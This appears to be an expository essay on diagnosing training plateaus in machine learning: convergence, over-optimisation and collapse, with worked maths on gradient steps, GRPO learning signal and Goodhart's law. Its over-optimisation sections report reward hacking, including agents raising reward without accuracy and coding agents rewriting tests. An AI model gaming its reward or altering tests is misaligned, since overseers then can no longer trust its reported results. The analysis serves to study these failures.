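# How to tell convergence, over-optimisation and irrecoverable collapse apart when a learning system stops changing

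## What it means for a learning system to stop changing

A learning system is anything that changes its state by a rule in response to data or feedback. Examples include a neural network in training, a person revising an opinion, and a research community sorting through rival theories. Most such systems eventually stop changing in some visible respect, and someone then has to decide what that means. The best records of this come from machine learning, because people who train a model plot its performance during training and can see when it levels off.

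In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. The model solved 81.7% of the 1,319 test problems before training and 93.0% after 50 steps. At steps 100, 150, 200 and 250 it solved 94.62%, 94.62%, 94.54% and 94.85%, so only four problems separate the lowest and highest of these scores. A stretch like this, in which the score does not change noticeably, is called a plateau.

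A plateau can have three explanations. In convergence, the model has settled on a good solution and has little left to gain. In over-optimisation, training has pushed the score past the point where it tracks what people wanted. In irrecoverable collapse, the model is in a degraded state that none of the available remedies can reverse. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a language-model agent that stayed collapsed through every late remedy in the study. Verma reads his own plateau as convergence and concludes that he should have ended the run earlier, which is hard to dispute with test accuracy in the mid-nineties.

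The right response depends on why the system stopped changing. If it has converged on a good solution, its trainers should stop training and save the money. If it is over-optimised, they should go back to an earlier version and correct the score before training again, because stopping alone leaves the damage in place. If it has collapsed, further training won't help, even with a better score, so they have to restore a copy saved before the collapse or start again from scratch.

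People do mix these up. Cody (2026), in *Entropy Collapse*, argues that they often take collapse for convergence, since in both cases behaviour grows less varied and one kind of output comes to dominate. Verma warns of a related confusion. A model that has learned all it can from a task calls for stopping, while a model whose reward no longer supplies a training signal calls for a new reward, and the two flatten in the same way on a reward plot. (He calls the starved condition "collapse" too. A change of reward repairs it, so it is not irrecoverable collapse, and the double use of the word is a nuisance throughout this literature.)

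### State, rule, score, goal, intervention

The *state* of a learning system is whatever it carries from one moment to the next that affects what it does. For a neural network that mainly means its parameters, or weights: the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input into an output. The *update rule* takes the present state and some new data and produces the next state. In most of machine learning the rule is a gradient step. One computes, for each parameter, how a tiny change in it would alter the loss (a score for which lower is better), and then nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss:

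new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each update. A state that the update rule leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*, which under this rule means a state where the gradient is zero. Updates also vanish when the learning rate falls to zero, which is common because many training schedules lower it on purpose. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the state saved during training, from which training can resume.

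The *score* is the quantity that people train the system on or judge it by, and the *goal* is what they want from it. On GSM8K the two nearly match, because a program checks whether the final number is right. They differed more for an agent that Verma trained to answer questions with a search tool. Its reward was the sum of five terms: partial credit for a correct answer, a bonus for answers that the retrieved text supports, and deductions for too many searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The bonus and the deductions applied whether or not the answer was correct, so the agent could raise its score without getting closer to the goal.

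An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the data, the reward, the settings or the state, made to move the system. *AutoRL* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that runs training jobs, gives representative examples. When a Qwen3-4B run stopped improving, the agents resumed from the checkpoint at step 100 and repaired a fault in how the grader matched answer options. They then changed the handling of entropy (roughly, how varied the model's outputs are), the penalty for repetitive looping, and the reference model that training keeps the learner close to. The first evaluation to beat the plateau's best score came at step 135, six steps after the entropy change. The changes were so close together that it is hard to say which of them caused the improvement.

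Cody uses "state" in another sense. He gives the system a fixed set of prompts, sorts the outputs into clusters of similar meaning, and calls each cluster a state. These states describe the system's behaviour and leave out its parameters. His paper generated no original datasets, so its definitions are more valuable than the numbers that illustrate them.

### Policies, entropy and group-relative training

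Much of the evidence on plateaus comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a probability distribution. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and the model writes by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities.

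*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. To compute it, multiply each option's probability by the logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign: H = −Σ p log p. With four possible next tokens and natural logarithms, it works out like this:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Effective number of options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
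| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

The last column is e raised to the power of the entropy, which gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. In the bottom row, the model has four options, but this effective number is barely more than one. Low entropy is not necessarily a fault, since a model asked for the capital of France should put nearly all its probability on one word. Cody therefore defines collapse by the failure of interventions and treats low entropy as only one symptom.

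Many of the language-model experiments use *group-relative training*, most often GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). A reward of 0.7 means little by itself, since the task may have been easy or hard, so GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and scores the attempts against each other. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In Verma's example, four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The gradient step then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, with a cap on how far one step can go. Many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model before training.

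If all four attempts score 1, or all four score 0, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the step. In his first serious run, Verma picked a task far beyond the model. Every attempt failed, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. With an easier starting task, the reward rose in the same set-up. So the reward can stay flat when the model has neither learned nor lost anything.

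### Four things that can stop

When people say that a model has stopped changing, they may mean its parameters, its behaviour, its score, or its performance on the goal. A plot of the score shows only one of these, and any of the other three can keep changing after the score levels off.

Parameters can keep changing after the score has stopped changing. Large networks have more parameters than they need, so large connected regions of parameter space give the same loss. In a common type of network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016) presents evidence from training paths that the weights make large movements through such flat regions when the loss seems to have converged. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms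 that do not converge*, take it as established that weights often oscillate indefinitely, and find that networks which train stably do better on new data even if their weights never settle.

*GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) gives a starker but less important example. In a regression problem, the loss stayed at exactly the same value for the last 1,000 iterations while the overall size of the weights kept oscillating between two bands about 10⁻¹⁴ apart. The paper argues that this is not rounding error, but movement on that scale wouldn't matter to anyone training a real model.

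Conversely, a model's behaviour can change a lot even when its parameters have hardly moved, because billions of tiny shifts can add up. After training a 14-billion-parameter model on maths, Verma found no weight that had shifted by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in its group. Yet the model's accuracy when reasoning at length on AIME, a competition-maths benchmark, fell from 0.458 to 0.222.

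A model's behaviour can also change while its score stays flat. In a run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, Verma's model had a mean reward of about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146. Over the run its policy entropy fell from about 0.508 to 0.296, so the model was narrowing its range of actions without earning more reward. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained two versions of one model to work at a computer's command line, cutting off the demonstrations at about 12,000 tokens for one version and 16,000 for the other. The two versions had almost the same number of successful attempts, 111 and 110, but the 12,000-token version solved 29 tasks at least once and the 16,000-token version only 26. The 16,000-token version's successes also took longer, averaging 12.7 rounds of interaction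 against 10.8. Because this compares two separate models rather than one model at two points in time, it shows only that nearly equal totals can hide different behaviour.

Finally, performance on the goal can change while the score stays the same. Verma's search agent with the five-part reward kept a training reward of 0.50 while the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct ones fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

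### Three questions

Convergence means that a learning system is at rest, over-optimisation means that its resting state does not serve the goal, and irrecoverable collapse means that the available interventions cannot move it. Whether a system has one of these properties does not determine whether it has another, and a system can have all three at once.

Observation can show whether a learning system has stopped changing if the observer specifies which of the four things should be still, and for how long. Convergence is the approach to a fixed point or a stable pattern of behaviour, whether or not that pattern is good.

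To tell whether a system has stopped at a point that serves the goal, we have to measure the goal separately from the training score. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) tries to distinguish "healthy convergence" from a poor local optimum, partly by checking whether the reward levels off at a stable high value. This helps only someone who already knows what counts as high on the task and whose reward still tracks the goal. Such a person would have learned very little from the search agent's 0.50.

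Finding out whether a stalled system can still change requires trying to change it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traced an early plateau to a schedule that had shrunk the learning rate. When the researchers restarted training from the plateau checkpoint at a constant learning rate, accuracy began to rise again.

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Tell*, ran a fuller test. They trained Qwen3-8B until neither its training reward nor its evaluation results had improved significantly for 30 steps, then tried several interventions from that checkpoint. Continuing the same training gave a peak score of 61.9% on three sets of competition problems. Their own method used reference solutions to steer the model towards correct answers through steps it might plausibly have taken unaided, trained it on the results, and then resumed reinforcement learning.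 It peaked at 66.8%. Five other interventions peaked between 52.1% and 64.1%, and two of them did worse than continuing the same training.

So the same flat checkpoint looked movable or stuck depending on what the researchers tried. *Recoverability* is therefore the chance that a stated set of interventions restores a stated level of performance within a stated budget. Irrecoverable collapse is a degraded state in which that chance is close to zero.

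## Convergence and the pauses that resemble it

A flat curve is weak evidence that a learning system has converged on something good. The rest comes from how the update rule behaves around where the system stopped, and a one-parameter learner is enough to show most of it.

### Fixed points, stability and basins

Let the parameter be x and the loss L(x) = (x² − 1)²/4. The gradient is x³ − x, so a gradient step with learning rate η replaces x with

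f(x) = x − η(x³ − x)

The fixed points of f, the values it maps to themselves, are −1, 0 and 1. The loss is zero at −1 and 1, and 0.25 at 0.

If the learner is slightly away from a fixed point x*, one step multiplies its displacement from x* by about f′(x*). A negative f′(x*) moves it to the other side of x*. The displacement shrinks towards zero if f′(x*) is strictly between −1 and 1, and the fixed point is then *locally stable*. The displacement grows if f′(x*) is below −1 or above 1. For this map f′(x) = 1 − η(3x² − 1). At a learning rate of 0.1, f′ is 0.8 at both −1 and 1, so each step reduces the displacement by about a fifth. At 0 it is 1.1, so each step increases the displacement by about a tenth.

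The *basin of attraction* of a fixed point is the set of starting values from which the learner converges to that point. With a learning rate of 0.1, every starting value between 0 and about 3.3 leads to 1, and every starting value between about −3.3 and 0 leads to −1. Two learners that start at 0.01 and −0.01 therefore finish far apart, and more training will not bring them together.

Suppose the learner has settled at 1, but the people running it want the behaviour it has at −1. Its loss and gradient are both zero, and it recovers from small pushes, but it is in the wrong place. The loss is the same at both points, so nobody could discover the problem from it.

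A zero gradient alone is even weaker evidence, because it also occurs at points that are not stable. In this map it occurs at 0, which is a maximum. With two or more parameters it can occur at a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as x² − y² does at the origin. It can also occur in a flat region. Many networks contain units that output zero for any negative input. If such a unit receives a negative input on every training example, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, however high the loss is.

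Training seldom ends at a saddle. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves that, under conditions on the saddle's shape, the set of starting points from which gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges to the saddle has zero volume. But a learner can stay near a saddle or a maximum for a long time. If the one-parameter learner starts at x = 0.000001, it takes about 120 steps to reach 0.1, while the loss falls only from 0.25 to 0.245. Thirty-odd steps later, the loss is below 0.01. Someone who stopped training at step 100 could have mistaken the plateau for convergence.

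This takes longer at flatter spots. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025), a study of gradient descent with random noise, identifies the number of derivatives that vanish at the critical point as crucial. At x = 0.1, the gradient of x² is 0.2, while that of x⁴, which has two more vanishing derivatives at the origin, is only 0.004.

A claim of good convergence therefore needs evidence that the system is at rest, that it returns after a small disturbance, and that no known solution within its reach serves the goal better. The last condition depends on what people have tried and have the resources to try, so any such claim is provisional. The stalled Qwen3-8B checkpoint met this condition only until researchers found a training method that improved it further.

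### A flat loss over moving parameters

Even establishing that a learner has stopped moving is difficult, because an averaged loss curve can be flat while the parameter is still changing. Raising the learning rate in the one-parameter example to 1.2 makes f′(1) equal to −1.4. The learner now overshoots and ends up alternating indefinitely between 0.73 and 1.14. Its loss alternates between about 0.054 and 0.022, so a plot that averages over many steps shows a flat line at 0.038, which looks like convergence. Cutting the learning rate to 0.1 would bring the loss down to zero.

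Something similar happens in large networks. In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, and Transformer-XL, a language model, on Wikipedia text. The weights did not approach a point where the gradient is zero in either case. On ImageNet, the loss stopped changing within each period of constant learning rate, while the size of the gradient stayed roughly the same. Even when they trained for 300 passes through the data at one constant learning rate, with no clear progress after about the fiftieth, the gradient did not vanish. It did go to zero on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection that the network can fit completely. The textbook picture therefore seems to hold when a network can fit all its training data, but not on larger problems where it can't.

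Zhang and colleagues propose defining convergence through an *invariant measure*, a probability distribution over states that the update leaves unchanged. In the hopping example, the distribution that gives 0.73 and 1.14 a probability of one half each is invariant because every step swaps the two. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the average change in loss per step over n steps shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√n, even if the gradient doesn't shrink. The theorem does not establish whether the loss settles at a good level. A second theorem, more useful to someone looking at a plateau, shows that if the gradient is not zero across the invariant distribution, some smaller learning rate lowers the expected loss on the next step.

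The movement can also carry a network a long way. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) trained five image classifiers for ten more passes through ImageNet after their original training had finished. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, computes each gradient from a random batch of examples.) The networks moved at nearly constant speed, and their squared distance from the starting point kept growing as a power of the number of steps. Kunin and colleagues attribute this to a combination of batch noise and oscillation. In a review of this and earlier work, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes weights that keep circulating around critical points after their overall distribution has become steady.

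Weights can also keep changing for reasons other than noise. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) describes a tiny network whose loss came close to zero after about 80,000 passes, while its weights kept drifting in one direction. Its neurons use the sigmoid function, which approaches 0 and 1 but reaches neither for any finite input. Slightly larger weights therefore always give a slightly smaller loss, so the weights drift towards a minimum at infinity.

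For real networks, then, rest and return have to refer to something looser than a single point in parameter space, such as the network's behaviour or a region. Chandramoorthy and colleagues argue that some statistics of the learned function can settle into the same distribution from different starting points, although the weights do not. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) proves a result about return to a region for two-layer networks, under its assumptions. Batch noise can push training out of a stable region, but with high probability training returns within a bounded number of steps, and exits become less likely as the loss falls.

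### Stops and stalls that come from the schedule

A learner also comes to rest wherever it is if its learning rate goes to zero. Suppose the one-parameter learner starts at 0.2 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the rate falls by 20% after every step. The learning rates then add up to only 0.5, which is too little to reach the minimum, and the learner halts near 0.32. The loss there is still 0.20 and the gradient is far from zero. If someone pushes the learner after it halts, it stays where the push left it and has no tendency to return.

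Rounding can stop the weights changing before the learning-rate schedule does. Computers store each weight to a limited number of digits, so a small enough update is lost. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the overall size of its language model's weights stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 0.0000015, and suggests that a precision limit of this sort may be the cause. Because further training was planned, the run ended at a learning rate above zero.

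A high learning rate can also produce a plateau, for the opposite reason. In the popular warmup–stable–decay schedule, the learning rate rises, stays at its peak for most of the run, and then falls. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) documents a small language model that trained at the peak rate from roughly step 20,000 to step 68,461. The loss hardly changed over those steps, and an observer took this for a stall. Most of the remaining improvement came after the rate began to fall.

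*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) explains this with a picture of a river in a steep valley. The model makes slow progress along the river while noise bounces it up and down the valley walls. To a first approximation,

expected loss = loss at the river + ησ²

where σ² is the strength of the noise. With η large and constant, the second term keeps the loss high. When η falls, the second term shrinks quickly, and the loss drops towards the level of the river. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the matching loss curve, with much faster improvement as soon as the decay begins, and describes the decay as revealing progress that the loss had not captured.

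That explanation differs from the one in *Daedalus-150M*, which attributes nearly all the remaining improvement to the decay phase itself. To decide between them for a given model, one could start two short decay runs, one from early in the plateau and one from late in it. If the later run ends with a clearly lower loss, the model was still learning during the plateau.

Restarting training after the learning rate has decayed takes little work but some care. *WSM* (2025) notes that extending a run once the decay has begun requires going back to a checkpoint from before it. *Daedalus-150M* recommends keeping that checkpoint to restart from, and adds that a fully decayed model needs its learning rate raised again before it can learn more. In the reinforcement-learning run whose early plateau came from a shrinking learning rate, restoring a constant rate at the plateau checkpoint was enough to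 restart learning.

### A test with no room left

A score can also stop rising because the test can't detect further improvement. Verma's arithmetic model levelled off at about 94.6% on GSM8K, getting roughly 70 of the 1,319 questions wrong. If we treat the questions as a random sample of arithmetic problems, the standard error of that score is about 0.6 percentage points. The model's real ability could have improved by another half a percentage point after step 100, and we couldn't tell from these results.

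The missing five points could also have more than one explanation. Some of the questions may be too hard for the model. Others may be badly worded or have a wrong answer in the key, and a better model would score no higher on those. A harder test of the same skill would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model with more to learn should still improve on it.

Whether such a ceiling counts as convergence depends on the goal. If the goal is only to answer school word problems correctly, Verma's reading is fine and the run is done. But if GSM8K is a proxy for general mathematical ability, the plateau shows only that the benchmark can no longer measure improvement.

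### Grokking and its reversal

Some plateaus end without anyone intervening. The best-known example is in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of binary operations. For division modulo 97 (dividing whole numbers in a system that wraps round at 97), the network trained on half of the table and was tested on the other half. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. In the meantime the loss on the unseen half got worse, which most practitioners would read as ordinary overfitting and a good reason to stop.

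Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Its timing is very sensitive to the amount of data. For one operation, when the network saw 25–30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median wait for generalisation by 40–50%. At that rate, five such cuts multiply the wait by between five and eight. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes they tried. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps even when it saw 95% of the table. It was impossible to tell from the accuracy plateau which of these runs would eventually generalise.

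Looking inside the network can help. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add up neighbouring numbers in a sequence. During the plateau the model looked broken. After about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs were identical to the next output, and its internal representations of different positions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction). Then it recovered by itself. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, but the model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens it draws on, was already shifting towards the right positions.

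To check that attention was the bottleneck, Gopalani and Hu changed its strength. Multiplying attention to the right positions by ten from the start of training made the model converge sooner and lowered the peak similarity to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the degenerate phase last much longer. They also found repetition and near-parallel representations early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of full-sized language models. So repetitive output, which many people would take as a symptom of collapse, can be a temporary stage of healthy training.

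Other plateaus of this kind persist because of a numerical fault. A classifier typically turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Prieto and Barsbey (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that without regularisation (weight decay and similar restraints) a network in a grokking task keeps scaling up its scores after it has fitted the training data. Eventually the exponential for the right answer is so large that rounding removes the others from the total. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the gradient vanishes and learning stops. They call this fault "Softmax Collapse", but replacing softmax with a function that avoids the rounding error allowed the network to grok without regularisation.

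A network may also still be changing after its test accuracy reaches its maximum. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of independent directions the network uses to represent its input symbols. This rank kept falling for tens of thousands of steps after the network generalised, and at the moment of generalisation it was often three to five times its final value. Two networks with slightly different limits on the size of their weights had ranks of about 46 and 48 at that moment. After long training, the first, which had only partly generalised, was still at about 42, while the second had dropped to about 12. In some networks the rank levelled off and then fell again much later, so a plateau in an internal measurement can be just as temporary as one in the score.

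More training can also undo the generalisation. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, without weight decay, for ten million steps. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 0.5, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this *anti-grokking* and also report it in a small transformer trained on modular addition. Their abstract describes the fall as a return to chance, which is too strong for the digits, where guessing would give 0.1.

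With weight decay, the digit network lost only a little accuracy, so the effect may be confined to training without it, which few people would choose for a real model. The effect resembles over-optimisation, although training accuracy, at least, could not rise any further. Anyone who kept a checkpoint from around the peak could restore the better network.

Prakash and Martin also propose a warning sign that needs no test data. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and look for eigenvalues far larger than a random matrix should have. In the first layer of the digit network, the average number of these outliers rose from zero at the peak to 7.5 at the end. But the network with weight decay had two in the same layer and had hardly deteriorated, so their presence alone is a poor measure of the damage.

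### A starved signal

In group-relative training, the model's success rate determines how often a question teaches it nothing because every attempt earns the same reward. Suppose that a program marks each attempt 1 or 0, that the model succeeds with probability p, and that it makes g independent attempts. Let m be the share of the group that succeeds. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the variance of the rewards within the group is

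V = m − m²

Over many groups, m averages p. The average of m² is p² plus the variance of m, which is p(1 − p)/g. Hence

E[V] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/g = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

The whole group succeeds with probability pᵍ and fails with probability (1 − p)ᵍ, so the share of groups with identical scores is pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ.

| Success rate p | Expected variance, 8 attempts | Identical groups, 8 attempts | Identical groups, 64 attempts |
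| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.017 | 85.1% | 27.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.140 | 16.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.219 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.98 | 0.017 | 85.1% | 27.4% |

With a success rate of 2% and eight attempts per group, every attempt fails in about 85% of groups, and these groups provide no learning signal. The remaining, mixed groups still provide a strong signal because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one success out of eight, the successful attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Under GRPO, the number of mixed groups therefore matters more than the variance inside them. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Verma describes, leaves out the division, so the variance matters too.

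Verma nearly shut down a working run because both the reward and the loss were exactly zero on about 70% of its steps. He was training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with pass/fail rewards and eight attempts per question. He had drafted the order to stop the run before he looked at the other steps, where some attempts passed and others failed, and the mean reward was 0.48.

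The 70% share of all-zero steps and the 0.48 average on the other steps imply that the questions differed greatly in difficulty. Most were far too hard for the model, and on some of the others it had roughly even odds. If all the questions had been equally hard, that share of all-zero steps would imply a success rate of at most 4.4%, and the other steps would have averaged no more than about 0.15. The average reward doesn't show this kind of mixture. A model that always solves half of its questions and never solves the rest has a mean reward of 0.5 and learns nothing.

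Verma calls the loss of learning signal "advantage collapse" and suggests logging the fraction of groups with zero variance to distinguish it from saturation, where the model has learned what it can from the task. If most groups have zero variance, the signal has run out. If groups still vary while the average is near a reasonable maximum, the model is saturated.

This rule has a weakness, because the formula gives the same result for p = 0.98 as for p = 0.02. In the GSM8K run, Verma's own example of saturation, about 64% of groups of eight would be entirely correct if each attempt at a training question succeeded with probability 0.946, and any spread in difficulty would raise that share. His finished model would look starved if judged only by its zero-variance fraction. He also recommends logging all-correct and all-wrong groups separately to judge whether the task is too easy or too hard,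 and those separate counts are the better guide here too.

Changing the algorithm does little for a question that the model never gets right. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a question contributes no gradient under GRPO, two other common methods, or the paper's own new method. Forcing the advantages to be non-zero is not enough either. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tests this on all-correct groups by adding k imaginary attempts with a reward of 0. In a group of eight, each real attempt then gets the same advantage, √(k/8), so the model still gets no information about which of its solutions was better. Qwen3-4B averaged 38.7 over eight benchmark results after ordinary GRPO, and 36.6, 32.9 and 35.9 after training with one, two and three imaginary failures.

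Verma's preferred remedy is partial credit, which lets two wrong answers receive different scores. The evidence for it is mixed. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used a graph-search task that their model could not solve at first. They tried methods with more frequent rewards, bonuses for diversity, and finer assignment of credit to individual steps, but none of them got learning started. They had to write their own versions of several methods, so a few of these failures may be due to the implementation. Mixing easier examples into the training set, with no change to the algorithm, eventually enabled the model to solve the original task.

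*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had more success with partial credit, on programming problems that the model had failed at every attempt. Rewarding only programs that passed all their tests produced no progress. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed produced some early learning, which then levelled off. But following this partial reward with the all-or-nothing reward raised the model's success rate by nearly 100 percentage points. The outcomes probably differ because partial credit only helps when some attempts earn more of it than others. A faulty program can easily pass three tests out of ten, whereas a hopeless attempt at a graph search may contain nothing to reward.

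Sometimes a system that has stopped improving only needs more training. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of short and long tasks. It proves that, under its assumptions, large jumps in difficulty lead to long stretches of near-zero reward on the next length up, each followed by a rapid rise to mastery. The rise requires a success rate above zero, and a run of failures cannot establish that the rate is exactly zero. After 1,000 failures in a row, a true success rate of 0.3% is still just about plausible, and at that rate about one in every 42 groups of eight attempts would contain a success to learn from.

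## Over-optimisation: when the score no longer tracks the goal

Training can also continue past the point where further gains in a system's score lower its performance on the goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes this kind of over-optimisation by comparing two points in a run, where the later point has a higher score but lower performance on the task.

Nobody can identify over-optimisation from the score alone, because performance on the goal may rise, stay flat or fall while the score climbs and then levels off. Verma's search agent is a borderline case because its reward stayed flat instead of rising while its accuracy fell, but the decline was still not visible in the reward.

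### Resting at the wrong optimum

An over-optimised system can still be changing, or it can have converged. Suppose a model controls one quantity x, the amount of detail in its answers. The score is 4x − x², which peaks at x = 2, and the goal is 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient ascent step on the score replaces x with 0.8x + 0.4.

| Step | x | Score | Goal |
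| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 2.95 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 3.95 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 1.98 | 4.00 | 0.05 |

After step 4, every update raises the score and lowers the goal. The learner settles at x = 2, where the goal is back at zero. This is a locally stable fixed point and the exact optimum of the score, so more training under the same score cannot help.

### Overfitting and proxies that were never any good

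Overfitting is a gap between training data and new data on the same measure, whereas over-optimisation is a gap between two measures and can appear on the training data itself. Applying the training score to new prompts distinguishes the two. The model has overfitted if the score drops, and is over-optimised if the score stays high while people find the answers worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In overfitting, the proxy is the score on a finite sample, and the goal includes performance beyond that sample. This is fair as mathematics, but overfitting and a biased judge need different remedies. More training prompts reduce overfitting but don't correct a judge that prefers long answers whatever the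 prompt.

A proxy can also be useless from the first step. Wahi describes a prompt change that raised the rate at which a judge passed a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Since nothing got worse, this was not over-optimisation.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored correctness. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 0.500 at step 15, 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 at step 45 of a 476-step run. On a larger set of 320 questions, it fell from 0.500 before training to 0.072 after. The checkpoints show no initial improvement, so a proxy that was bad from the start fits the data better than the familiar over-optimisation curve that Sahoo and Shenk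 describe. This affects the remedy, because the run seems to contain no good intermediate checkpoint to return to.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

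In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so picking high scores also picks lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If goal and error are independent and normally distributed,

expected goal = average goal + (score − average score) × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

If the goal and the error have equal variances, an output that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average. A higher score therefore still means a better output on average, and Gao and colleagues conclude that this variant alone cannot produce a decline under those assumptions. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

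The *extremal* variant occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then reward absurdly long ones. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to this variant.

In the *causal* variant, someone changes the proxy but not what made it informative, as when a teacher alters the grades. In the *adversarial* variant, a second agent pursues its own aims. In a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, for example, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for adversarial strategies. Four years later, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists rewriting tests among the typical exploits of coding agents.

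Manheim and Garrabrant apply "overoptimization" to all of this, including cases where further optimisation is merely ineffective. Here the term covers only cases where further optimisation does harm.

### The curves of 2022

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then trains on those predictions. Finding where the predictions stop tracking the goal would require many more human judgements, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

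They measured how far optimisation had moved a policy by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the initial policy:

KL = average of log(new probability of the answer / initial probability of the answer)

The average is over answers drawn from the new policy. KL is zero if the two policies are the same, and large if the new one often gives answers the old one would almost never give. The fitted curves use its square root, d = √KL.

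The two optimisation methods were *best-of-n* and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. For each method, the gold curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning, where α and β are positive fitted constants.

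| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
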